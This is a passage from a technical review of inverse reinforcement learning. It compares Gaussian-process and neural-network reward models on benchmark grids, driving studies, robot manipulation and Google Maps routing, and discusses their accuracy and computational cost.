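Having many features does not by itself make a reward hard for a Gaussian process to learn. Bengio and LeCun stress that the difficulty depends on how much the function varies, and that smooth functions of many inputs can be easy for a kernel method. Objectworld with twelve colours has many features, but its reward is constant over large regions, and GPIRL did well on it.

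They also argue in their chapter for depth (several layers of learned functions), but Binaryworld gives that argument little support. A network with one hidden layer represents the reward exactly, and they class such networks as shallow. They describe a similar network for parity, with one first-layer unit for each possible threshold on the number of ones. Neural networks have the advantage on Binaryworld because training can adjust their first layer.

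### Stacking two Gaussian processes

Jin and colleagues kept the GP and changed the features that its kernel compares. In Deep GP IRL, a first layer of GPs turns each cell's given features into a few latent features, which nobody observes directly, and a second GP computes the reward from these. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute each latent feature as $h^m = K_{XW} K_{WW}^{-1} v^m$. Here $X$ contains the features of all cells, $W$ contains inducing points chosen from them, and $v^m$ contains the values of latent feature $m$ stored at those points.
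2. Compute the rewards as $r = K_{HZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} u$. Here $H$ contains the latent features of all cells, $Z$ contains inducing points in the latent space, and $u$ contains the rewards stored there.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equations for these rewards and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, as in GPIRL.

Each step can use an ordinary smooth kernel. The count is a weighted sum of the nine features, so apart from a constant it consists entirely of degree-1 functions, which the kernel shrinks least. A first-layer GP can therefore learn it without representing high-degree parity. If one latent feature is close to the count, the second GP only has to learn a function with ten possible inputs. Both functions are easy to learn, but their composition is very hard for a single GP with the same kernel.

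Training is more complicated than in GPIRL. Ideally one would average the probability of the demonstrations over all possible latent features and stored values, but this integral has no closed form. The latent features enter it through the second layer's kernel, and the rewards affect the demonstrations only through planning. Jin and colleagues therefore use variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the demonstrations $D$. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

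$$\log P(D \mid X) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{M} + \mathcal{L}_{G} - \mathcal{L}_{KL} + \mathcal{L}_{B} + \text{a noise term}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the MaxEnt log-likelihood of the demonstrations.
- $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the GP prior's log-probability of the stored rewards, much as in GPIRL.
- $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ measures how far $q$ has moved the first layer's stored values from their prior.
- $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a penalty on the uncertainty that remains in the latent features once the inducing points are known.

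The last two terms, together with the GP prior, discourage latent features that are more complicated than the demonstrations require. The method makes $\mathcal{L}_M$ computable by having $q$ assign single values to the latent features and the stored rewards, so it produces a point estimate of the reward.

### What Deep GP IRL gained on Binaryworld

With 128 demonstrations, Deep GP IRL recovered the reward map more accurately than GPIRL and three linear methods. Jin and colleagues also plotted the cells by two of the given features and then by two latent features. Good, bad and neutral cells are mixed together in the first plot and form separate clusters in the second. The latent features therefore separate the rewards, but the plots don't show that either latent feature is the count.

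Both GP methods had a satisfactory EVD on the training grid, but Deep GP IRL did much better than the other on new grids.

A single GP behaves like a lookup table, which would explain this. On the training grid, GPIRL can do well by storing high rewards for the patterns where the expert settled, because its walker can go to the same cells. On a new grid, it has to recognise good cells from their patterns, and the demonstrations may have covered only a small part of the 126 good patterns. A method that has learned something like the count can recognise the rest.

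### Learned features or a parametric form?

A neural network differs from GPIRL in two ways. It learns its own features, and it is parametric, with a fixed number of weights instead of a set of stored rewards. The original comparison changes both at once, and Deep GP IRL helps to separate them:

| Method | What it computes from the nine colours | Result on Binaryworld |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MaxEnt IRL | one weighted sum | cannot represent the rule |
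| BNP-FIRL | learned conjunctions | poor |
| GPIRL | cell-by-cell similarity to stored patterns | inaccurate on unseen patterns |
| Deep MaxEnt IRL | learned weighted sums, then thresholds | accurate |
| Deep GP IRL | learned latent features, then similarity | accurate, also on new grids |

A network and a GP both do well, while linear MaxEnt IRL does badly even though it is parametric. So the network probably succeeds more because of its learned features than because of its fixed number of weights. BNP-FIRL also learns features, but they are conjunctions, which are poorly suited to a rule about a count. The learned features must also combine all nine cells efficiently.

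As on Objectworld, Jin and colleagues did not compare Deep GP IRL with a neural network on binaryworld. Their results for GPIRL also look better than those of Wulfmeier and colleagues, who describe it as struggling, so we can't use curves from the two papers to make that comparison.

Later work with neural rewards also leaves this question open. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) extended Binaryworld to experts who pursue different rewards. One part of its network computes features that all the experts share, and a small separate part for each intention turns these into a reward. The paper's two baselines were earlier methods for several intentions, neither of which used a GP reward.

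The choice of benchmark also matters, because Wulfmeier and colleagues designed Binaryworld to have strong interactions between features, just as Levine and colleagues had chosen tasks that are hard for linear rewards. A rule in which one more blue cell turns the best reward into the worst is about as hard for a smooth kernel as a rule on nine cells can be. Few real preferences are likely to be that abrupt. A more realistic difficulty is that the reward depends on a combination of the raw features that nobody supplied. A single GP with one weight per feature is then at a disadvantage even if the reward itself is smooth.

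## What do the driving experiments show?

Researchers have tested nonlinear rewards on simulated driving, where they can score a learned reward by its expected value difference (EVD), and on recorded driving, where they can only measure how well it predicts what people did. GPIRL's main driving results come from a simulator, and those of Deep MaxEnt IRL come from recordings. No study seems to have trained both methods on the same driving data.

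### Driving fast except near the police

Levine and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway on which all other vehicles move at the same constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Every other vehicle is either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The agent should drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when it is within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

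As with campfires and buckets, a weighted sum cannot represent this reward, because extra speed is good on an empty road but bad beside a police car. A large negative weight on nearby police can even encourage speeding, since the quickest way to get away from the police car may be to overtake it at full speed.

The features are the agent's speed, its lane, and about 30 distances to the nearest vehicle of each type ahead and behind in each lane. Only the speed and the distances to police vehicles matter for this rule.

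Levine and colleagues drew between 2 and 64 demonstrations of 32 steps each from the MaxEnt policy. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than linear MaxEnt IRL and FIRL on the training highway, but much better on new random highways. They conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features. For example, if most of the police on the training highway happen to drive in the right-hand lane, a reward for keeping left lets the agent speed without meeting them, but it may fail on a new highway where the police are on the left. When the features were the distances themselves, the linear methods had trouble even on the training highway. A second rule, against speeding in the right-hand lane, gave similar results.

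Levine and colleagues also collected up to 16 demonstrations from people who were trying to follow the police rule in the simulator. The true reward is still known, so the EVD still applies, but the mistakes are human. GPIRL again recovered the rule more accurately than the other methods, and did about as well as with synthetic demonstrations. They take this as a sign that the MaxEnt model describes human mistakes reasonably well, which would also support Deep MaxEnt IRL. But someone who knows the rule and occasionally slips is close to the ideal case for that model, so a driver who always brakes too late would be a harder test.

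Jin and colleagues ran Deep GP IRL on a version of the same task, with a highway half as long and a top speed three times that of traffic. Deep GP IRL had a lower EVD than GPIRL, which in turn beat the linear methods. With 64 demonstrations, Deep GP IRL also had the lowest probability of speeding. Measuring speeding separately is useful because an agent that meets few police cars can speed near each one and still lose little value.

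Jin and colleagues report the EVD only for the training highway. In the 2011 experiments, the methods differed mainly on new highways, so it is unclear whether the extra GP layer helps there, where it would matter most.

Neither comparison includes a neural network. The police rule is a conjunction, much like the rule in Objectworld, so a small network could certainly represent it. It is less clear whether the network would learn the rule from a few dozen demonstrations, because most of the distances are distractors, and the 2015 network seemed to overfit distractors on Objectworld.

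### A golf cart in Milton Keynes

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) applied Deep MaxEnt IRL to real driving. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart for more than 120 km along walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. They had to get past bollards, bike racks, parked cars and stairs, but did not have to deal with road traffic. The model covers the cart's path but not its speed.

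Two laser scanners on the cart measured the distance to the surfaces around it. The researchers projected these measurements onto a 25 by 25 m grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.25 m wide. Each cell has three values: the mean height of the points measured there, the variance of their heights, and whether the cell was visible to the scanners. The variance is almost zero on flat ground and high at a wall. The researchers also estimated the cart's position from stereo camera images and used it to convert each drive into a series of moves between cells.

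The result is a grid world with about ten times as many cells as Objectworld and more than 25,000 demonstrations, compared with at most 128 in Objectworld. Each demonstration is 12 to 15 m long. Together they total at least 300 km, about two and a half times the distance actually driven, because neighbouring paths overlap by 50 to 60%. Wulfmeier writes in his thesis that increasing the overlap produced more paths but did not improve the model. Without overlap there would still be some 8,000 to 10,000 paths.

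The overlap also matters when some paths are held out for testing. *Watch This* randomly assigns 95% of the paths to training and 5% to testing. If paths are drawn independently, about nine in ten test paths have both neighbours in the training set. With an overlap of at least one half, those neighbours cover the whole test path, so the scores mostly measure prediction on stretches that training paths already cover.

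### A network with two branches

The network takes the three numbers for every cell and returns a cost, or negative reward, for each. As on the benchmarks, a plain chain of convolutional layers can do this, but each output then depends only on a small neighbourhood. A 5 by 5 filter followed by a 3 by 3 filter covers 7 by 7 cells, or 1.75 m on a side, and a wall somewhat further away may well affect where people drive.

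Max-pooling lets the filters in later layers cover a larger area of the grid. It divides the grid into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If the blocks are 2 by 2 cells, a 3 by 3 filter in the next layer covers 6 by 6 cells with the same nine weights. Pooling also makes the output less sensitive to an object's exact position. This helps with laser scans, which get sparser with distance, so the same bollard produces a different pattern at 3 m and at 10 m.

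But pooling discards exact positions. The later layers can detect that a block contains an obstacle but not which cell it is in, and a gap between two bollards may disappear. The multi-scale network therefore has two parallel branches, one with pooling and one without. It keeps their outputs as separate channels, and the last layers learn to combine them. A cell's cost can then depend both on whether there is a wall nearby and on whether the cell itself is free.

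### Learned costs against a hand-made map

The baseline was a cost map with hand-written rules. It marked a cell as an obstacle if the heights measured there varied too much, treated unseen cells as blocked, and enlarged every obstacle by the cart's radius.

With no true cost map for Milton Keynes, the researchers used three measures other than the EVD, all of them better when lower:

- The negative log-likelihood is minus the log-probability of the demonstrated paths under the MaxEnt model.
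- The path distance, a modified Hausdorff distance, measures how far the demonstrated paths lie from paths that the model generates.
- The share of missed paths is the proportion of drivable paths that the map wrongly classifies as blocked.

The third measure also needs examples of bad paths. To avoid crashing the cart, the researchers used the laser scans and photographs to draw artificial collision paths, as many as there were real paths. A path counts as blocked if its cost is above a threshold, which they set low enough to block every collision path.

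| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance | Missed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 0.441 |
| Plain network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 0.471 |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 0.206 |

The multi-scale network is best on all three scores. If the first score is an average per path, the difference of 12.7 means that a typical driven path is about 340,000 times as probable under the multi-scale network as under the hand-made map. This ratio builds up over the roughly 50 or 60 cells that a path crosses, so each move needs to be only about a quarter more probable.

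Wulfmeier points out that the networks should score better on log-likelihood, because their training maximises it. Log-likelihood also penalises the hand-made map if its costs are on the wrong scale, even if it ranks routes correctly. This is because doubling all costs in the MaxEnt model makes the modelled driver less random without changing the lowest-cost route. The share of missed paths is a fairer measure of the hand-made map, since it depends only on the order of the costs.

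On that measure, two of the three networks did worse than the hand-made map. The plain network predicted the drivers much better than the map did but missed slightly more drivable paths. The pooling network missed every drivable path, although its likelihood was almost the same as the plain network's. The threshold was set to exclude every collision path, so the pooling network must have given at least one of them a reward at least as high as that of any path people had driven. A reward can therefore predict people well on average and still be useless for deciding where it is safe to drive.

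The strict threshold exaggerates such failures. Wulfmeier reports that it was easy to get the share of accepted collision paths below 5%, but that removing the last few greatly increased the number of missed paths. The difference between 0.206 and 0.471 may therefore depend on a few difficult collision paths.

### One degree of tilt

A second test changed the assumed angle of one scanner. Wulfmeier reports that an error of as little as 1° can produce false obstacles. At 12 m, a tilt of 1° shifts the measured height by about 21 cm. The two scanners then give different heights for flat ground, which raises the variance in the cell, and the hand-made rules classify the ground as an obstacle.

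With the miscalibrated scanner, the hand-made map missed 97.1% of the drivable paths, while the multi-scale network missed 52.5%. The network's path distance was 0.267, compared with 0.432 for the hand-made map.

Wulfmeier's explanation is that the network learns to separate false obstacles from real ones, as long as the input contains enough information. This implies that the network was trained on miscalibrated scans, while the hand-written rules were left unchanged. An engineer could have adjusted the rules or fixed the calibration, but only after noticing the tilt, whereas the network can learn to correct for it without anyone noticing. Fixing the calibration would have been the better remedy, because the hand-made map missed fewer paths with a well-calibrated scanner (0.441) than the network did with a miscalibrated one.

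### No Gaussian process ran on these data

*Watch This* compares its neural networks only with each other and with one set of hand-written rules. The reported comparison includes neither a GP nor a linear MaxEnt reward. The paper argues that a GP reward could be intractable with so many demonstrations, and Wulfmeier repeats the argument in his thesis, but neither work tests it.

The study shows that Deep MaxEnt IRL can train on tens of thousands of real demonstrations, using simple laser statistics as input, and that the trained model predicts these drivers' behavior better than a hand-designed cost map. Performance also differs enough among the three network designs to show that architecture matters a great deal.

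The Milton Keynes result supports the claim that the network scales, but it does not prove that a neural reward is more accurate than a GP reward on real driving. The evidence on accuracy still comes from Objectworld and Binaryworld. A GP that uses only the three numbers in each cell would probably do badly because it could not take the surroundings into account, though the plain network's results show that including some of the surroundings isn't enough either. A GP with well-chosen features of the neighbourhood might have been competitive. Testing both models on a few hundred of the paths would have provided some evidence, and would also have shown how many demonstrations the network needs to beat the hand-made map.

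### Starting from the hand-made map

A demonstrated path touches about 50 of the 10,000 cells, and the error signal is zero wherever neither the real nor the modelled driver goes. This sparse feedback did little harm on the benchmarks, because the same features occur all over the grid. In laser scans, distant objects look different from near ones, and the network gets little feedback on the distant ones. Its cost maps were noisy at long range and showed obstacles where there were none.

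Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained the network to reproduce the hand-made cost map. This step is ordinary regression with a target for every cell, and it needs no human labelling because the rules generate the targets. They then continued training it with Deep MaxEnt IRL, stopping early so that the demonstrations refined what the network had learned without erasing it.

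| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.402 | 0.286 |
| Network from random weights | 47.535 | 0.218 |
| Network pretrained on the hand-made map | 46.767 | 0.182 |

These likelihoods are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the paths were shorter and the inputs normalised. Most of the improvement in likelihood comes from learning itself, and pretraining adds only 0.77. Pretraining has a larger effect on the path distance, which it reduces by a further 17%.

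Pretraining has a larger effect on which paths the map accepts. Wulfmeier and colleagues varied the threshold instead of fixing it at zero collisions. Pretraining clearly raised the network's precision, the share of accepted paths that are drivable. This brought it close to the hand-made map's precision, while the network accepted far more of the drivable paths. The hand-made map was still the most cautious of the three.

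The experiments also include examples where the rules fail. The rules can mark a slope as blocked because it exceeds the height limit, and mark stairs as drivable because they stay below it. In an underpass, the scanner measures both the floor and the ceiling, and the rules treat them as one tall obstacle. The pretrained network treated slopes as drivable and stairs as blocked, correcting errors in the map it started from. Each situation is shown in a single picture chosen to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often the network gets stairs right.

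All the learned maps showed obstacles beyond about 13 m from the cart, whatever was there, because the demonstrations were roughly that long. The modelled driver sometimes went further but the real driver never did, so the error signal there was negative and training raised the cost. Wulfmeier and colleagues present this as a safety feature, since the length of the demonstrations sets how far ahead the cart relies on its sensors. The high cost beyond that distance also clearly reflects how the data were cut up rather than what drivers want.

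Pretraining gives the network something like the informative prior that a GP user would specify directly. A GP can take the hand-made map as its prior mean, and its reward then returns to that map in places unlike all the inducing points. With pretraining, the hand-made map influences the network only through its starting weights. How much of that influence remains after training depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

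The follow-up journal article, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), brings together the direct mapping from sensor data to costs and the refinement of a hand-made map. It too emphasises stairs, slopes and underpasses, which the demonstrations rarely include.

### Other recordings of traffic

A Volkswagen study includes the linear baseline that was missing from the Milton Keynes work. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) recorded three drives along a route in central Hamburg. Their planner generates many possible manoeuvres in every planning cycle and scores them with a weighted sum of 15 features, such as acceleration, distance from the lane centre and closeness to the kerb. A neural network takes the features and actions of the previous cycle's manoeuvres as input and predicts the 15 weights for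 the next cycle. The reward is linear in the features at any moment, but the weights change with the situation.

They compared this network with a method that groups the demonstrations into clusters, each with its own weights, and with linear rewards fitted separately to each type of situation. The measure was the distance between the planned and the human path on test stretches:

| Situation | Result for the network |
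|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% closer than clusters, similar to the separate linear rewards |
| Stopping, starting and turning | 21% closer than clusters, similar to the separate linear rewards |
| Stopping and starting | similar to clusters, 13% closer than the separate linear reward |
| Following a lane | further away than both |

The separate linear rewards have the advantage of extra information, since someone must tell the planner which situation it is in. The network performs about as well without that information. On straight stretches, it performed worse because it could change the weights in every cycle. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of its predictions in simple situations, where the simpler rewards were good enough.

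They also report that the expected distance to the human path fell during training by 78% for the network, 74% for the clusters and 60% for a single linear reward. The first two reductions are inflated because the random initial weights of those methods made their starting distances larger. This study didn't include a GP either.

Some research on near misses between road users uses both GP and neural rewards. Andrade Lanzaro's thesis, *Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian interactions using inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), uses video from a congested intersection in Shanghai. One model learns the motorcyclist's reward with GPIRL and takes the pedestrian's behaviour as given. The other uses multi-agent adversarial IRL, which models both road users as decision-makers who respond to each other. It trains a neural network to distinguish recorded paths from simulated ones and derives the rewards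 from that network. The second model predicted paths and evasive actions better. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* reports the same ranking for such conflicts in Shanghai.

This result doesn't show that neural rewards are better than GPs, because the number of decision-makers and the training method change along with the reward model. The change in the number of decision-makers could easily account for the result. When a motorcyclist and a pedestrian are about to collide, each swerves or stops partly because of what the other is doing. A model that fixes the pedestrian's behaviour in advance leaves out the pedestrian's reaction to the motorcyclist, whatever function it uses for the reward. Even so, Andrade Lanzaro found both models reasonably accurate on post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the point of conflict and the other reaching it.

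Nasernejad's *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms* (2021) applied the same two methods to pedestrians and vehicles in Shanghai. Both predicted the pedestrians' paths and evasive actions with high accuracy. Nasernejad credits the strongly nonlinear reward in the multi-agent model with capturing more complex behaviour, but the design has the same confound, because the models differ in both the type of reward and the number of agents. A fair test would put a neural reward into the single-agent model, or a GP reward into the multi-agent one, and change nothing else. No such test on recorded traffic seems to exist.

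## How much did neural networks improve scalability, and what stayed expensive?

In each training iteration, GPIRL and Deep MaxEnt IRL fit the reward model, query it for the reward of every state, and plan by solving the soft Bellman equations for those rewards. Replacing the GP with a neural network reduces the computation needed for fitting and querying, but not for planning.

### Counting the operations on Objectworld

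For a GP with $m$ inducing points and $d$ features, Levine and colleagues put the time to build the kernel matrix at order $dm^2$ and the time to invert it at order $m^3$. GPIRL repeats both steps at every iteration because the kernel settings change. Computing the reward of a new state is much faster. Once the $m$ numbers in $K_{uu}^{-1}u$ are stored, it takes $m$ kernel values and a weighted sum, which is order $md$. A network query takes about one multiplication per weight, regardless of the number of training demonstrations.

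Wulfmeier and colleagues at first overstated the difference in query time between GPs and neural networks. In the July 2015 version of their paper, they wrote that GP query time is cubic in the number of inducing points, which is true only if one inverts the covariance matrix again for each query. In the final version, they wrote only that query time depends on the number of points.

Suppose an Objectworld grid has four distances per cell, GPIRL uses 200 inducing points, and the network has two layers of three units. At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 44 sweeps of the soft Bellman equations reduce the initial error to 1%. A rough count of multiplications per iteration is then:

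| | GPIRL | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 8.2 million | 0.06 million |
| Querying all 1,024 cells | 0.8 million | 0.03 million |
| Planning | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

The network cuts the total from about 10 million to 1.2 million. Planning makes up about a tenth of the work with the GP and more than nine tenths with the network, so any further large reduction has to come from planning. On a grid this small, an ordinary computer can do either amount of work in a fraction of a second.

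### If every visited cell became an inducing point

The cubic term becomes a problem when $m$ is large, and GPIRL uses every visited state, so $m$ grows with the demonstrations. *Watch This* uses about 25,000 paths from golf-cart recordings in Milton Keynes, each about 15 m long, on cells 0.25 m wide. That is about 60 cells per path and 1.5 million visited cells in total. Many of the paths overlap, but the laser scans of a place change with the cart's position, so the same spot usually has different features on each path.

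A kernel matrix for 1.5 million points has 2.25 trillion entries and takes 18 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Inverting it would take about $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about four days per iteration on a processor that performs $10^{13}$ operations per second. Wulfmeier and colleagues were therefore right that GPIRL, used this way, could not have handled their data.

But there are other ways to choose the inducing points. Levine and colleagues note that the number needed depends in principle on how complicated the reward is. Each cell in Milton Keynes has only three features: height, variance, and whether it is visible. Combining 30 heights with 30 variances, for both visible and unseen cells, gives 1,800 points and a 26-megabyte matrix.

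This GP would need little computation, but it would ignore everything around the cell. Including a neighbourhood of 7 by 7 cells raises the number of features to 147, which is too many for any regular grid of points to cover. One would have to pick a few thousand representative neighbourhoods, which might not be enough. For a local kernel, the number of features is therefore a more serious obstacle here than the number of demonstrations.

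Research on GP regression has since raised the limit in several ways:

- Sparse variational GPs can adjust the positions of the inducing points during training and learn from small batches of data. The cubic cost then applies to a fixed $m$, however large the data set.
- Exact GPs on graphics processors (GPUs) avoid inverting the matrix. They solve the equations iteratively and compute pieces of the matrix when needed, so the whole matrix never has to fit in memory. By 2019, researchers had used this approach for regression on more than a million points.
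- Deep kernels pass the inputs through a neural network and use a GP to compare the outputs. A convolutional network could summarise each cell's neighbourhood in a few numbers, for example.

These GP methods don't all suit IRL equally well. The exact methods rely on measured outputs with Gaussian noise, but IRL has only the expert's actions. Sparse variational GPs are a better fit because the log-likelihood is a sum over demonstrations, so one can train on a few at a time. Deep GP IRL already used a variational bound in 2015. Deep kernels would help by learning which states count as similar, but anyone who uses one has accepted the main argument for networks, that the model should learn its own features.

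### Planning limits both methods

In Milton Keynes, each path has its own map and goal, so planning has to be done separately for each path. Values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, across a map 100 cells wide. Doubling the map's width and height quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of sweeps, so planning takes eight times as much work, while computing the rewards takes four times as much.

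To keep the driving task manageable, Wulfmeier and colleagues limited the cart to a small set of moves around its current cell, which they say was necessary for tractability, and left its speed to a separate part of the planning software. A reward model that needed less computation would not have removed either restriction.

Dividing the state space into a grid is impractical for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so even ten values for each gives $10^{14}$ states. Exact planning also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows when the arm is pushing a plate into a rack.

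Levine and Koltun had already avoided the grid in 2012, while using a GP reward, by solving an approximate planning problem around each demonstrated path. Finn, Levine and Abbeel point out in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) that this approach still needs a known model of the dynamics.

### Replacing the planner with samples

Finn and her co-authors, who included GPIRL's first author, Sergey Levine, estimated by sampling what earlier methods had computed exactly. With deterministic moves, the MaxEnt probability of a path with total reward $R(\zeta)$ is $\exp(R(\zeta))/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R)$ over all possible paths. To calculate $Z$, the soft Bellman equations have to cover every state. Guided cost learning instead generates $M$ paths and uses

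$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

where $q(\zeta_j)$ is the probability of generating path $\zeta_j$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that some paths come up more often than others.

The estimate depends heavily on $q$. Suppose there are 1,000 possible paths, where one has a total reward of 0 and the others have -10. The true $Z$ is about 1.045. If we draw ten paths uniformly, we miss the good one 99% of the time and get an estimate of 0.045, which is too small by a factor of 23. If we instead draw the good path with probability one half, and it comes up in five of the ten draws, the estimate is 1.045.

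The best $q$ is proportional to $\exp(R)$, which is the behaviour of the MaxEnt expert under the current reward. Finding it would normally mean solving the planning problem, so Finn and colleagues approach it gradually:

1. Run the current policy a few times and add the resulting paths to those from earlier rounds.
2. Update the reward network with the demonstrations and the samples.
3. Improve the policy slightly for the new reward, using simple linear models of the motion fitted to the latest samples.

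For $N$ demonstrations, the gradient in the second step is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial R(\zeta_i)}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\frac{\partial R(\zeta_j)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(R(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

The first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the samples. The gradient is the same as in Deep MaxEnt IRL, except that weighted samples replace the expected visit counts. The policy also no longer has to be optimal before each reward update.

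They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each of two tasks. The comparison was with relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method that does not adapt $q$. Both used neural rewards, and the table gives the share of successful attempts:

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
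|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Both methods used a neural reward, so the difference between the first two columns comes mainly from the adaptive sampling. The network mattered too, because the robot never managed to pour the almonds with a simpler cost function that had no hidden layers. A GP could have used the same gradient, but the study did not test one.

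The 34% result shows that reusing the learned reward is risky, since a new policy trained on it often failed at the pouring task. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned rewards tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

Finn and colleagues' networks, which had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks, also needed regularization beyond weight decay. They penalized abrupt changes in the cost along a path and demonstrations in which the cost did not fall steadily. An attempt to learn costs directly from camera pixels failed because too many different cost functions fitted the data.

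### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods soon followed. They train a policy until a second neural network, the discriminator, can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The best-known examples are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) and adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018).

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) applies AIRL to recorded traffic. The discriminator receives an observation and an action and outputs $D$, the estimated probability that they came from a human driver rather than from the policy. In AIRL it has the form

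$$D = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is the learned reward function and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes this action. Suppose $\exp(f) = 0.6$ for braking in some situation, and the policy brakes with probability 0.2. Then $D = 0.75$, and the policy receives a training reward of $\log(D/(1-D)) = \log 3 \approx 1.1$ for braking, so it learns to brake more often. As it does, $D$ falls towards one half and the training reward falls towards zero.

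Each round runs a little ordinary reinforcement learning instead of solving the planning problem completely. This makes the method usable with continuous states and actions, and Rawat and Rust cite guided cost learning and AIRL as having scaled to continuous control.

GAIL still needs a simulator to train the policy, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, stress that it must correctly represent the feasible actions and the dynamics of the transport network. Training can also become unstable. If the discriminator correctly labels every action the policy takes, $D$ stays close to zero and provides little signal for improving the policy. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* counters this by adding random noise to the experts' actions, which smooths the boundary between expert and policy actions.

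In transport research, *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a progression from linear MaxEnt IRL to neural rewards and then to AIRL for larger problems. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2026 study that applies AIRL to readers of serialised fiction and includes the chapter text in the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) covers the use of expert demonstrations to train reward models for language model responses. The case for a network is strongest when the input is text, because a GP with one relevance weight per feature has no obvious features to compare.

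### Two hundred million states in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, kept explicit planning and made it cheaper. Their road network has 200 million states, and each of the 110 million training routes needs a planning problem for its own destination. Wulfmeier was one of the researchers on the project. They reduced the work in four ways:

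- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel.
- They merged road segments that have only one exit and split up complicated junctions. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.
- They started the soft Bellman sweeps from the value of the best single route to the destination, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This saved 16% of the time.
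- They modelled the driver as choosing probabilistically for the first ten steps only and following the best route after that. This version trained 70% faster than standard MaxEnt IRL and was slightly more accurate.

Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years. Worldwide, IRL raised the share of car routes that exactly matched the driver's choice to 49.6%, from 42.8% with the earlier system, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns.

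The reward was partly deep. It combined a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every edge in the road graph. Tests in nine metropolitan areas show how much each part contributed for cars:

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.7% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number per edge | 360 million | 49.3% |
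| Neural network and one number per edge | about 360 million | 50.3% |

The network is only 0.7 percentage points better than the linear reward, and it adds 1.0 points when combined with a separate reward for each road segment. Most of the gain comes from these per-segment rewards, which are essentially a lookup table. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model corrected the error with a large positive reward on that segment, which no general function of road features could have learned. Per-segment rewards can't transfer to a new map, but Google Maps has little need for that, as most roads stay where they are.

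The network has a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Adding it to the per-edge numbers lowers the negative log-likelihood from 26.7 to 2.9. A navigation service needs only the best route, but forecasting how traffic divides between routes requires the probabilities.

Query time hardly matters in this application because Barnes and colleagues compute the reward of each edge once, store it, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. A GP's rewards could be stored the same way. With 1,000 inducing points and 20 features, 200 million queries would take about $4 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, or less than a second at $10^{13}$ operations per second. Training the GP would be harder, since the rewards change at every step. The study did not include a GP, and outsiders can't add one to the comparison because Google can't release the trips for privacy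 reasons.

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues wrote that a main limitation of such route models was still the need to repeatedly solve a separate planning problem for each destination. They also found little evidence that learned rewards transfer between road networks.

### Scoring a short list of trajectories

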